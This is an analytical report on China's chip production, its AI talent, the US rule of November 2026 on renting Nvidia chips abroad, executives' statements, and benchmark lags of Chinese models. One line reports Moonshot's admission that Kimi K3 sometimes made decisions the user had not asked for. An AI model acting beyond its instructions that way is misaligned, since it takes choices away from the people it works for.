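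Huawei alone would use 45,000 wafers a month only if yields were less than a third of those assumed here. That is possible, since outsiders don't know the actual yields. But Huawei has said that it can't get enough advanced chips for both phones and accelerators, so SMIC probably doesn't have much unused capacity. In early 2026, the factories were either producing much less than the higher estimates or wasting most of their silicon.

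American Affairs repeats a calculation by Huang that multiplies 100,000 wafers by 30 good dies per wafer to get three million AI chips a year. This works only if 100,000 is the number of wafers used for AI chips in a whole year. At 100,000 wafers a month, the result would be 36 million dies a year.

Even the lower plans would greatly increase China's capacity, though they are modest by world standards. According to SMM, the industry association SEMI put worldwide capacity at 7 nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expected it to reach 1.4 million in 2028. A capacity of 100,000 wafers a month would be about 7% of that 2028 total.

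Knowledge of how to make the chips is spreading beyond SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. A second manufacturer makes the industry less vulnerable to sanctions on SMIC, but Hua Hong needs its own lithography machines.

The supply of immersion lithography machines makes the reported goal of adding capacity for 500,000 wafers a month by 2030 very hard to believe. At 30 immersion exposures per wafer, the expansion would take about 70 good ASML machines, or more than 400 Chinese machines with a sixth of the output. Aishengna reportedly plans to build 20 of the Chinese machines in 2027.

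## Disagreement over whether China lacks AI talent

Chinese insiders disagree about whether the country has enough skilled people for its AI laboratories and chip factories. According to the leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's prospective investors in May 2026 that China had almost no talent gap with the United States, and that the small gap came from running fewer experiments. Others think China has plenty of able researchers but too few who will work on unproven ideas. In the chip industry, insiders complain of a shortage of experienced engineers.

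### What the insiders mean by talent

Liang had been less confident in 2024. In ChinaTalk's translation, he accepted *Waves*'s suggestion that the 50 best people in the field might not work for Chinese companies, but thought China could perhaps train such people itself. He described DeepSeek's staff as mostly new graduates, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years before. He said nobody on the team behind the V2 model had come back from overseas.

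At the January panel, Yao Shunyu said that Chinese researchers enthusiastically take up a problem once someone has shown it can be solved. Pre-training is difficult, for example, but Chinese teams know it is possible and can usually work it out within months. Fewer people take up long-term memory or continual learning, because nobody knows whether the methods will work. Yao blamed the economy and the business environment as well as culture. He also thought that American laboratories might differ more from one another than from Chinese ones, and that OpenAI's head start of about a year could explain much of the gap.

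In ChinaTalk's translation, Lin Junyang said wealthy Americans kept funding early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, while wealthy Chinese people would have chosen something safer. He thought this was changing. Tang Jie, who conceded a research gap in company laboratories, named Lin and Yao as examples of younger people willing to take risks.

Ren Zhengfei was more relaxed about losing people to the United States. He called America "fertile land for talent to grow" at a November meeting with programming contestants, according to Huawei's minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025). He thought it was good that young Chinese people went there, because China also benefits from the technology they help create. He said China now had fertile soil too, but needed to catch up faster.

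Ren also said that Meta's signing bonuses, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, had caused little excitement on Chinese social media because young people no longer envied such jobs. Seven or eight of them, he said, could start a company and keep all the shares. But social media reactions are weak evidence of what the few people who receive such offers will do. Ren was speaking to contestants and coaches from more than 30 countries, so he had reason to make China sound attractive, although he said Huawei was not asking them all to join.

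These speakers are describing different things. A country can have many researchers while its best ones work abroad. It can have brilliant graduates who have never trained a large model, or people who train large models well but rarely invent new methods. Chip manufacturing requires a different set of skills.

### How many researchers, and where they work

China does not lack people who can publish at the highest level. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz et al., 2025) collected author affiliations from every paper accepted that year by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submitted papers. Tsinghua University ranked first and Google second, followed by Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

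However, a ranking of institutions favours large universities, and an author with two employers can count for both. It also misses researchers whose employers keep their work secret, especially those at the American companies with the best closed models.

The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, had earlier sampled authors from the same conference and used their first degrees to estimate where they came from. In 2019, 29% came from China, but only 11% worked at Chinese institutions. By 2022, nearly half came from China and 28% worked at Chinese institutions. KrASIA reports that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Since American institutions employed 42% of the sample, about 16% of all the authors were Chinese graduates working in America. About a third of the Chinese graduates therefore worked in America, down from 56%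 in 2019.

Either more Chinese researchers were staying in China from the start, or those in America were leaving. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tested the second possibility in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank. The 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 who came from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere, so departures explain little of the change.

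With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79% to 92%. The result also covers only researchers who were already in America in 2019, not students who have since decided not to go.

The ten who returned are also influential despite their small number. Two founded companies, two took senior AI jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. Yao's move from OpenAI to Tencent is a more recent example of an influential return. There are no good current counts of such moves from American AI companies, so it is unclear whether they have become common or only attract more attention.

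### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They used the institutions listed on each person's publications in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of the 201 people with usable data, 111, or 55%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had an American affiliation at some point, but for 31 of them it lasted just one year.

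In June, the Hoover Institution (2026) extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations it could trace, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire careers in China. If the other 85 had all stayed in China, the share would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. The true share is probably closer to 65%, because the authors with missing data in the first study had published very little and were probably junior.

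Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* (2026) describes DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China, but the Hoover figures do not support this. Hoover had usable data on 28 of the 31 people who worked on all five early papers, including V2's, and half of those 28 had spent time at foreign institutions. This also seems to contradict Liang's statement that the V2 team included no returnees, though he may not have counted people who had been abroad only briefly.

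OpenAlex may also have confused some authors with other people of the same name. In the 2025 study, Liang moves repeatedly between China and the United States, but *Waves* described his background as local. The study's list of American institutions includes the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen and a cancer hospital, which are unusual employers for people who build language models.

Such mistakes would make the share of home-grown researchers look too small. They would also add the other person's citations to the DeepSeek author's record, which could exaggerate the finding that authors with American experience are the most accomplished. But other errors would make the home-grown share look too large, since a person who studied abroad without publishing there would appear never to have left China.

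The Hoover Institution also found that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and concluded that America has a problem keeping researchers. The sample cannot support that conclusion, because everyone in it had written papers for a Chinese company. If 90 of every 100 Chinese researchers in America stayed and ten went home, a study of a Chinese company's staff would mostly include people who had gone home, and would wrongly suggest that nearly everyone leaves. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with people who were in America.

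Liang was nevertheless right that China can train most of the people it needs for a leading laboratory. It is harder to measure whether they are as good as OpenAI's researchers.

### Experience with large models

Zegart and Johnston used citation counts to argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had suggested. The researchers had a median of 249 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 authors listed on a report about OpenAI's o1 model. DeepSeek's 31 core authors had a median of 501, but a fair comparison would be with OpenAI's core authors, not its whole team. By 2026 the median for all DeepSeek authors had risen to 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers.

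Citations do not measure skill at training large models. In spring 2026 the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories and found that many of their core contributors were still students. He writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, do not offer internships. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) adds that the Chinese internships last one or two years and give students the same access to data and computing power as full-time employees. Most of these interns had not studied abroad.

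Chinese laboratories therefore give many young people early experience, but the interns can learn only from the experiments their laboratory can run. Lambert found that a shortage of Nvidia chips was holding everyone back. But experience may lose its value quickly. Within a few years, developers have shifted their attention from larger models to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and then to agents. Lambert thought students adapted well because they had fewer old assumptions to give up.

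He also thought Chinese researchers were more willing to do unglamorous work and less likely to fight for their own ideas. This helps because a large model combines many small improvements, and someone has to leave out good ideas that do not fit with the rest.

### Chip engineers

Experience matters more in chipmaking than in AI research. Commenting on Liang's 2024 interview, ChinaTalk argued that a bright person in their twenties can advance AI algorithms, while chip manufacturing usually requires a doctorate and years in industry. China's EUV project fits this description, since it relies on former ASML staff.

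There is no good current figure for how many experienced engineers the industry lacks. Part of the shortage may come from how engineers are spread across companies. Many Chinese chip design companies make similar products, so each may be short of experienced people even if the country has a fair number. If so, the mergers that chip executives called for in 2026 could ease the shortage without anyone training more engineers.

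Ren said that three years before the November meeting, Huawei had hired more than 3,000 graduates from universities in remote regions, and that they had since passed the company's technical certifications and were working in chipmaking and precision manufacturing. Geopolitechs' translation calls them technicians. They can help a new factory run its machines, but they have not yet had time to take several generations of chips from development into mass production.

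Huawei also uses foreign expertise. Ren said that it had set up a research centre in Moscow and worked more closely with Russian mathematicians, and that Belarusian research on heat had helped it develop cooling technology outside American control. This expertise does not replace experience on a production line. A shortage of such experience may partly explain SMIC's low yields, but outsiders cannot easily distinguish its effects from those of the limits of SMIC's machines.

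### Would more chips produce better researchers?

Liang's explanation for the remaining gap is plausible. To test an idea for improving a model, a researcher trains one version with the change and one without it, then compares them. Doing this hundreds of times makes a researcher better at guessing which ideas will work. Researchers with less computing power get less of this practice.

Yao's explanation starts earlier, when researchers choose what to work on. If they choose only problems others have already solved, more chips will speed up their work but will not lead to a new approach.

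The two causes are hard to separate, because a shortage of chips also makes risky research less attractive. Suppose each unproven idea has a 5% chance of success. A team that can test 100 ideas has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, while a team that can test ten has a 40% chance. The second team's manager would have good reason to prefer proven methods, even if both managers were equally bold. What looks like a cautious culture might change once the team had more chips.

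Some observations could still help to tell the explanations apart.

| What to observe | If the main cause is too little compute | If the main cause is too little risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven problems that need few chips | Chinese researchers work on them as often as Americans do | Chinese researchers avoid these too |
| Chinese laboratories with more compute per researcher | They invent more new methods | They invent no more than the others |
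| A laboratory that suddenly gets more chips | The same staff produce more original work | The same staff build larger versions of known designs |

Continual learning may be an example of an unproven problem that needs few chips. Liang told investors that looking for a method mainly required ideas. Yao said Chinese researchers were reluctant to work on the problem. If both are right, a shortage of chips cannot explain the reluctance. But Yao was giving an impression, and Tang and Liang both said their companies were interested in continual learning. Counting each country's papers on it would provide better evidence, although it would miss unpublished work.

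DeepSeek's reputation also suggests that originality does not depend simply on compute. According to Interconnects, researchers at other Chinese laboratories respect DeepSeek most for how it chooses and carries out research, although they think ByteDance and Alibaba have far greater resources. Liang argued similarly in 2024 that "more investments do not equal more innovation", because otherwise big companies would have monopolised innovation.

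That argument weakens his later claim but does not refute it. How much researchers learn depends on how much compute each of them can use for experiments. DeepSeek had High-Flyer's Nvidia chips early on and did not treat serving customers as its main goal, so its researchers may have had more compute for experiments than Alibaba's. The companies do not publish the figures needed to check this.

DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. If the leaked transcript is right, most of its H-series chips arrived only in spring 2026. If its existing researchers now start producing more new ideas, that would support Liang's view. Chinese universities offer another test. Tang told the panel that a year or two earlier, companies had 10,000 GPUs while universities had none or one, but that the difference might now be only tenfold. Professors do not have to meet Alibaba's delivery commitments, so they should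 be freer to use their new chips on risky ideas.

Chinese graduates have succeeded in America, so a Chinese education does not prevent people from doing leading research. Their success does not show which explanation is correct, however, because researchers who move to an American laboratory get more chips, different managers and often much more money.

Lambert's conversations give Yao some support. Several lab heads wanted to encourage more ambitious research, but some technical leaders doubted this would happen soon because China would first have to change its education system and how it rewards researchers. They badly wanted Nvidia chips but did not seem to think chips alone would be enough.

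Responding to Lambert's account, an employee of one of the laboratories said that Chinese engineering culture helps with fast execution but often crowds out broader thinking. The employee also said that rivalry between laboratories was real and that people might have hidden it from a visitor. They may have been equally guarded about other subjects.

### Chinese methods used abroad

In 2024, former OpenAI employee Andrew Carr used the training setup from DeepSeek's V2 paper for his own models, according to ChinaTalk's translation of the *Waves* article. Foreign researchers would have little reason to use Chinese laboratories' methods if those laboratories only copied.

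V2's new attention design supports Yao's view of what Chinese companies lack. One AI researcher told *Waves* that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the planning stage because they lacked confidence. But DeepSeek's team also needed enough chips for months of testing, so the case does not rule out Liang's explanation.

The design saves memory, which is especially valuable to a company with few chips. Other recent Chinese methods have similar aims. Yang Zhilin told the January summit that Moonshot's new attention design, Kimi Linear, ran six to ten times faster than the usual kind. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) describes a Tencent model that generates text more efficiently because it does not produce one token at a time, and a DeepSeek model that compresses text into images so that it can process more at lower cost. The shortage of chips seems to have steered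 Chinese researchers towards efficiency without stopping them from inventing new methods.

These methods show that Chinese laboratories do more than copy, but Yao's main criticism, that China had yet to lead a new paradigm, still applies. His example of a new paradigm was OpenAI's o1, which used reinforcement learning to make a model much better at reasoning. The Chinese methods make an existing type of model more efficient to run, which is a smaller step.

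Secrecy also makes it hard to establish who developed a method first. Nolan mentions an argument that OpenAI or Anthropic may already have used methods like Tencent's and DeepSeek's without publishing them, in which case the Chinese researchers would have rediscovered them. But closed laboratories can also adopt Chinese methods without disclosing it, so public examples may understate Chinese influence.

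The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers* notes that Microsoft's research laboratory in China produced ResNet, an image-recognition design from 2016 that Tesla later used in its autopilot. At the time, Chinese universities mostly adapted American ideas. ResNet shows that able researchers were already working in China, but Microsoft gave them both computing resources and an American company's research culture, so the example does not show which mattered more.

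Chinese institutions have since produced prize-winning research. A team from Peking University and ByteDance won a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2024, and a member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers in 2025. Both awards came after the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. They are some evidence against the view that originality depends on having as much compute as one's rivals, but two prizes are a small sample and China's total compute was still growing.

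Chinese laboratories still often follow America's lead. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes technicians who built models with Anthropic's Claude Code, although the service is blocked in China, and researchers who judged new models by Western evaluators' results. Yao might think this shows that they are reluctant to set their own direction. But following others also requires fewer chips, because a laboratory that copies a successful method does not have to repeat all the experiments that failed.

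## What Tencent, Alibaba and other companies said as chip rules tightened in 2026

Chinese researchers train partly on Nvidia chips rented from data centres outside China. The United States restricted these rentals in November 2026. Tencent and Alibaba reported quarterly results the same week, so their executives had to tell investors almost immediately what the change would cost.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

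Since October 2023, the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules did not specify whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold computing time to a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. Many companies assumed that renting computing time was legal. The law firm WilmerHale calls the law before November "less settled" in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the leading importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

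A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarises a report by The Information that Moonshot also rented chips in China to train Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model of July 2026. No single supplier had enough Blackwell chips, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers, and its engineers improved the network between the separate data centres. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, alleged that Moonshot had also used Nvidia systems in Thailand despite the export controls.

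That month, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Chinese companies could easily rent GPUs abroad, which made some of the controls pointless, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

### What the November rule restricts

BIS released its new rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). For each chip:

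TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The National Law Review calculated how much of each Nvidia product would exceed the threshold.

| Nvidia product | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
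| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is low for a company that wants to train a leading model. If 758 H100s achieved a third of their peak 8-bit speed, they would take almost seven months to train a model with 49 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro has, on 30 trillion tokens.

BIS adds together data centres that pool their capacity, so a developer renting a few hundred chips in each of several places would stay under the threshold only if the sites ran separately. A large training run needs its chips to work together, so separate sites are more useful for inference, where each can serve different users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference.

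The rule also has exceptions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that companies that file a report can still rent chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or content for users. The National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. BIS will judge licence applications case by case. Some operators that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

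BIS also now reads its 2023 rule broadly, saying that the phrase "for an entity" has always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under BIS's reading, a data centre built mainly for one Chinese customer may have been involved in violations for three years, so its owner has a strong reason to find other customers. The courts might disagree. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority.

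Less capacity may also be available for anyone to rent. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries.

### Tencent expects slower training but no harm to its cloud business

Tencent's executives spoke to analysts on 18 November, after BIS released the rule but a day before it took effect. Martin Lau, the company's president, said the restrictions would affect training and probably slow development of Tencent's next model in the near term, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. HK01's account of the call, *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*, adds that companies could now get less advanced computing power abroad whether they rented it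 or built their own data centres. Lau said Tencent might work with partners in other regions.

Reports of the call don't give an original or new release date for the model, so it would be hard to prove Lau wrong. But EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reported that Tencent had said the model "would be delayed".

Tencent was much more confident about its cloud business. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said the business mainly ran inference, and that Tencent's more efficient models needed only a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. He did not expect the rule to substantially harm cloud revenue, which had grown 35% in a year.

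A year earlier, Tencent had told investors that keeping scarce AI chips for its own use was limiting cloud growth. Its finances at the time support that explanation. Tencent's results release for the third quarter of 2025 reports capital spending of 13 billion yuan, 24% less than a year before, and free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan, so the company could have afforded far more equipment. In the same quarter of 2026, capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan, and Pony Ma, the chief executive, said cloud growth had accelerated partly because Tencent had allocated more computing power to customers, as The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* reports. Demand for WorkBuddy, its AI assistant for office work, also contributed.

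Tencent expects capital spending to stay near its current level through 2027 and then fall. Its managers think the same kind of equipment will be clearly cheaper by 2028, according to IT之家's *腾讯：更多企业转向国产芯片，将助推国内供应链建设提速*. This price forecast is hard to reconcile with Huawei's view that the world will be short of AI chips until about 2029, and China perhaps for longer. Prices might still fall if each new chip did more work for the same money, but Tencent may be too optimistic.

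### Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028

On Alibaba's earnings call on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, chief executive Eddie Wu said it would affect the next year's products and services. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the next fiscal year, which begins in April 2027, and by more than 50% again in 2028, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*.

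Revenue from AI cloud and computing services had just grown 53%, to 61 billion yuan for the quarter. Another year at that rate would take it to about 93 billion yuan a quarter. Growth of 30% to 45% would take it to 79 to 88 billion, which is 5% to 15% less. That shortfall would be substantial, but the business would still be growing quickly.

Wu also said Alibaba might reduce its capital spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. He thought China's shortage of computing power would probably be worst in 2027 and 2028. But he kept a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in the fiscal year ending March 2031, so he was presenting the slowdown as temporary.

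Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Alibaba and Moonshot rely more heavily than other developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Alibaba may therefore expect more harm from the tighter chip rules than Tencent does. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent is reported to have said how much of its computing power it rents abroad.

### Moonshot and Zhipu may have to wait longer for their next models

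The forecasts for Moonshot and Zhipu come from unnamed sources in a Reuters report of 26 November. Moonshot had released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. One source said the company expected the usual six months between releases to become 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, because capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027.

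Companies may keep some access, since BIS may grant licences and small rentals remain legal. Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe, although the limit on data centres applies there too. It has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the delay began before the new rule could have had much effect. One source attributed it partly to better American safeguards against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Zhipu still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. EconoTimes, citing a Bloomberg broadcast, blamed the existing delay on the latest restrictions and did not mention distillation.

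Moonshot has also had trouble with distillation, and a source told Reuters that it had turned to Google's and Meta's models for training data. The company denies that K3 owed its performance to distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards mostly affect post-training, and so smaller updates, while limits on remote computing affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Zhipu was therefore able to release GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while its model of about 3 trillion parameters remained unfinished.

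### How much weight the statements deserve

Lau and Wu were speaking to investors, who decide whether to buy shares partly on the basis of what executives tell them. Regulators can punish a listed company for knowingly misleading investors, and shareholders can sue. Such lawsuits are common in the United States, where Alibaba's shares also trade. Lin Junyang, by contrast, is unlikely to be sued over the 20% chance he gave at the January panel.

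Statements about the present carry more legal risk than forecasts. Tencent warned in its 2025 results release that its forward-looking statements might prove incorrect and that investors should not rely on them too heavily. Wu's statement that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on chips from its own design unit, T-Head, was either true or false when he made it, while his forecast for cloud growth in 2028 could prove wrong even if he made it honestly.

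Reuters's sources do not face the same liability to investors that companies do. They may know more about delays than a company would admit in public, but they can also exaggerate, and readers cannot judge their motives.

Alibaba had financial reasons to spend less, apart from the chip rules. Its free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter, and its shares had fallen about 40% during the year as investors worried about weak consumer demand and the cost of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. It had also announced a $10 billion share sale in August to pay for data centres and other computing infrastructure. Blaming an American rule for a smaller building programme is more comfortable for executives than citing a lack of cash. The rule does make overseas data centres harder to equip, so both explanations may be true, but Wu's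 reported remarks do not show how much each contributed.

Tencent's quarterly revenue fell short of analysts' forecasts as growth in games slowed, and The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports negative free cash flow of 69.1 billion yuan. Without advance payments for computing power, free cash flow would have been a positive 16.9 billion yuan, so those payments came to about 86 billion. Despite these results, Tencent's executives did not use the rule to prepare investors for weaker cloud sales. They had an incentive to reassure investors, because Tencent's shares had fallen the day before the call. Lau's warning about training is more credible because it was bad news for the same investors, though it also lowered expectations for the next model.

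### Running models on domestic chips

Chinese state media gave a more positive account of the same weeks. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, released its SenseNova Loop-9B model on 17 November. More than ten Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads, had it working on their chips the same day, according to Chen (2026) in the *Global Times* article *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*.

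To provide this "Day 0" support, engineers have to adapt the model's operations to each chip, fit its data into memory and divide the calculations among processors. Customers can then test a new model without waiting for Nvidia hardware, and they depend less on any one supplier.

But running a small model is much easier than training a large one. The name Loop-9B suggests 9 billion parameters, which would take up 18 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. A single Huawei Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fit on one chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. Training needs more memory than running a model, because the system also has to store the corrections to each parameter and a record of earlier ones. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45 terabytes for a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing that much would fill more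 than 300 Ascend 950DTs before they processed any text. Developers use thousands more chips so that training finishes in a reasonable time.

Chen cites Zhipu as an example of training on domestic chips, but the example is about inference. Zhipu said that its GLM-5.3-Flash model ran entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips during an unannounced trial and processed 62 trillion tokens before its formal release. Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so the trial needed at most as much arithmetic as training the same model on 21 trillion tokens.

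Answering users' requests, however, requires less coordination among chips than training a model does. A small group of chips can answer a request without waiting for other groups, and a failed chip affects only a few requests. In training, a slow link or a failed chip can hold up thousands of other chips.

The experts in Chen's article make a similar distinction. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said that same-day support helped with inference, but that training very large models required a lot of computing capacity, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and fast connections. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said that some domestic clusters could already handle pre-training and post-training. He thought income from inference could help pay for better training chips, but did not expect closer cooperation to close China's computing gap quickly.

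Support from ten chipmakers does not mean a developer can use their chips as one large pool. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, considers poor compatibility between different makers' chips a major obstacle to using them more flexibly.

### Training on domestic chips

Wu made the strongest claim about training. He said Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, and he expected the company to use mainly T-Head chips for training in 2027 and 2028. Eventually, he said, Alibaba, its partners and its customers would train the great majority of their models entirely on domestic chips.

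He had an interest in making T-Head sound capable, because the unit had confidentially filed for a Hong Kong listing earlier that month. Accounts of the call do not include how many T-Head chips Alibaba was using, or whether it was using Nvidia chips for part of the work. Fong, a columnist for The Standard, cautioned in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that manufacturing, packaging and software remained "formidable hurdles".

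Other developers are also moving toward domestic chips, but with less certainty. Lau said that Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the long run, and Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Neither statement means that suitable chips are available now. Developers can also keep using the Nvidia chips already in China, because the rule on overseas data centres does not apply to them. A researcher quoted by EconoTimes estimated that Chinese-made chips provide only about a third of the AI computing power in the country.

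Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at a competitive speed. Chan said the real test would be how well models trained entirely on domestic chips perform. Alibaba said in September that Qwen 4 was in training, so it may be one of the first large models to provide such a test, if Alibaba discloses which chips it used for pre-training. DeepSeek did not disclose this for V4.

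## How far Chinese models trail, by their makers' account and by outside tests

Chinese companies disclose far more about how well their models perform than about the chips that trained them. Most of their leading models are open-weight, so outsiders can repeat the tests. The developers publish their scores beside those of American rivals, and several admit that their models fall short. Outsiders have estimated the lag at three months to more than a year, and by some measures of computing power it is about two years.

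### What developers write about their own models

DeepSeek has given the clearest explanation for its shortfall. Its December 2025 technical paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, lists three weaknesses compared with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. V3.2 had narrower knowledge of the world "due to fewer total training FLOPs" (arithmetic operations), needed more tokens to produce an answer of the same quality, and was worse at complex tasks. DeepSeek planned to widen the model's knowledge by using more compute for pre-training.

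The need for extra tokens is easy to miss in a table of scores. DeepSeek made a version of V3.2 that reasons at greater length, and it earned a rating of 2701 on problems from the programming site Codeforces, almost the same as the 2708 earned by Google's Gemini. But its answers averaged 77,000 tokens, 3.5 times Gemini's 22,000. Generating the extra text takes more computing power, which is a drawback for a company short of chips.

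In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months" in reasoning, one of the model's strengths. On agent tasks, DeepSeek said only that V4-Pro was slightly worse than the leading closed models.

The knowledge scores don't fully fit the explanation DeepSeek gave in December. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, V4-Pro scored 57.9%, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.6% but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which both scored about 46%. OpenAI and Anthropic have much more compute than DeepSeek, so training compute can't be the only thing that determines how many facts a model learns. The choice of training text and the model's size probably matter too.

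DeepSeek also tested V4-Pro on 30 programming tasks from its own engineers' work. The model completed 67% of them, one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 70%. When DeepSeek asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro could be their main coding model, 52% said yes and another 39% leaned toward yes. Respondents complained that the model made trivial mistakes and misread instructions.

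When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, it also admitted on its website (Kimi, 2026) that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with "a noticeable gap in user experience". Moonshot did not blame the gap on compute. The other weaknesses it listed were that K3 sometimes made decisions the user had not asked for and could give unstable answers if software failed to pass back its earlier reasoning.

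By September, DeepSeek was claiming that its new, smaller model matched leading closed models on the vast majority of benchmarks and could complete over 95% of real-world tasks (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). But it warned in the paper's conclusion that similar scores do not mean the model is as good as the best closed systems on the hardest problems.

Developers have some reason to report scores accurately, because anyone who downloads the model can check them. But they choose which tests to publish and which rivals to include. The main table in DeepSeek's September paper compares V4.1-Flash with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It leaves out Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which DeepSeek names as top models in the paper's conclusion.

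### How a score becomes a number of months

Dborin, in *Prediction*, describes how analysts convert a score into a delay:

lag = date the follower reached a score − date a leader first reached it

V4-Pro scored 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, when DeepSeek released the model on 24 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, had the same score, according to DeepSeek's December paper. V4-Pro was therefore about five months behind on this test.

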